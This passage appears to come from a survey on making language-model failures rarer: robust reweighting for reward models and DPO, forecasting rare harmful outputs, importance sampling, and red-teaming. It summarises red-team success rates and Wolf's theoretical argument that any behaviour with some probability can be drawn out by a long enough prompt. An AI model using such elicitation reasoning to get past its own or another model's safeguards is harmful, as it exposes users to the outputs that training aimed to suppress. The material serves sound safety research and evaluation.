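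Here $D_0$ is the training mix and $d$ is the share of probability that would have to move between prompts to turn one mix into the other. With $\rho = 0.1$, the method protects against shifts of up to 10 per cent. In each batch, it takes 10 per cent of the weight from the examples on which the model does best and gives it to the one on which it does worst. In a batch of ten equally weighted examples, the worst would count double and the best would not count at all.

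Mandal and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models and to DPO. The next table shows how often a 2-billion-parameter reward model ranked pairs of answers correctly on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

| Training | All categories | Reasoning | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3 | 66.8 | 45.0 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 72.7 | 68.9 | 44.3 |
| $\rho = 0.2$ | 72.9 | 71.4 | 42.5 |
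| $\rho = 0.4$ | 61.0 | 52.1 | 33.5 |
| $\rho = 1$ | 46.4 | 44.7 | 32.3 |

A little robustness improved overall accuracy slightly and reasoning accuracy by more, but lowered accuracy on hard chat questions. Higher settings made results much worse. At $\rho = 1$, all the weight in a batch can go to a single example, which may be mislabelled or impossible to judge.

The chat models were less sensitive. With PPO, most settings matched or slightly improved on the standard version. With DPO, $\rho = 0.8$ raised scores on all three test sets, by 1.4 to 3.5 points, but $\rho = 1$ lowered one score from 69.2 to 64.5. The method doesn't specifically protect against an occasional bad answer to a familiar prompt, because it reweights prompts but still uses the average reward for each.

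### Estimating failures too rare to observe

To know whether training has made a very rare failure even rarer, a developer must estimate its probability without waiting for it to happen. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion by ordinary sampling would take about three billion failure-free trials.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test to predict rare behaviours in a large deployment. It starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is writing a particular text, this chance can be calculated by multiplying the model's token probabilities, even when it is tiny. Most of the risk in the deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest values.

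The paper finds that the logarithm of these highest values follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-12}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-9}$. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from 12 to 9. Two more tenfold increases would shrink it to about 5.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about 9 in a million. In this way, a test with 1,000 queries can forecast the highest risk in a deployment 100 times larger.

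The forecasts can vary with the choice of test queries, and deployment outcomes also depend on chance. The forecasts are useful only if real users ask similar things, so a developer who tests on polite questions cannot forecast what hostile users will provoke.

Another approach, importance sampling, favours inputs that are more likely to cause the failure, then corrects for the oversampling. If failure-causing inputs turn up 10,000 times as often as normal, a failure rate of one in a million becomes 1 per cent, which is easy to measure. Dividing by 10,000 recovers the original rate. RePULSe uses a similar correction when it weights the search model's outputs.

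*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares methods for estimating how often, over random inputs, a particular rare token will be a model's most probable next token. It averages each method's error over eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text. In one small model, two importance sampling methods had average errors of 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 for the best method based on the model's internal activity and 6.5 for a constant guess. In a second model, the corresponding errors were 3.2, 3.2, 4.9 and 6.9.

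*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same task for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Harmful answers can take countless forms, so they are much harder to define than a single token. Applying these methods to them would also require an automatic judge, and at such low rates even a few false alarms would outnumber the real failures.

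### Failures that someone provokes

Developers hire red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave, to find failures that ordinary use would rarely reveal. Touvron and colleagues report that as they refined Llama 2, the number of successful prompts its red team found fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. At the lower rate, ten people working an eight-hour day would still find 36. The fall doesn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, because the refinements included other changes and the rate also depends on the testers' skill and persistence.

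Zhao and colleagues also ran an automated attack on ten prompts, and it appeared to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe. They counted an attack as successful if even one of 1,000 answers was bad.

Training that makes a failure rarer without removing it may not protect against a determined attacker. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf (2023) proves within a theoretical framework that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and that longer prompts can make it more likely. This would apply to almost any behaviour, since a language model gives every finite answer some probability.

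The framework treats a model's output as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components. It assumes that the components produce distinguishable text, so a prompt that fits the bad component better gives that component more weight in the answer. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million and each sentence of a prompt doubles its odds. After 20 sentences, the two components are about equally likely. If training had left the bad component with a weight of one in 1,000, this would have taken 10 sentences, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer only doubles the length of prompt required.

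Real models may not behave like such a mixture, and training could make them respond differently to suspicious prompts. The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that it is easy to find. It covers only the model, so a separate filter on prompts or answers could still stop a harmful answer from reaching the user.
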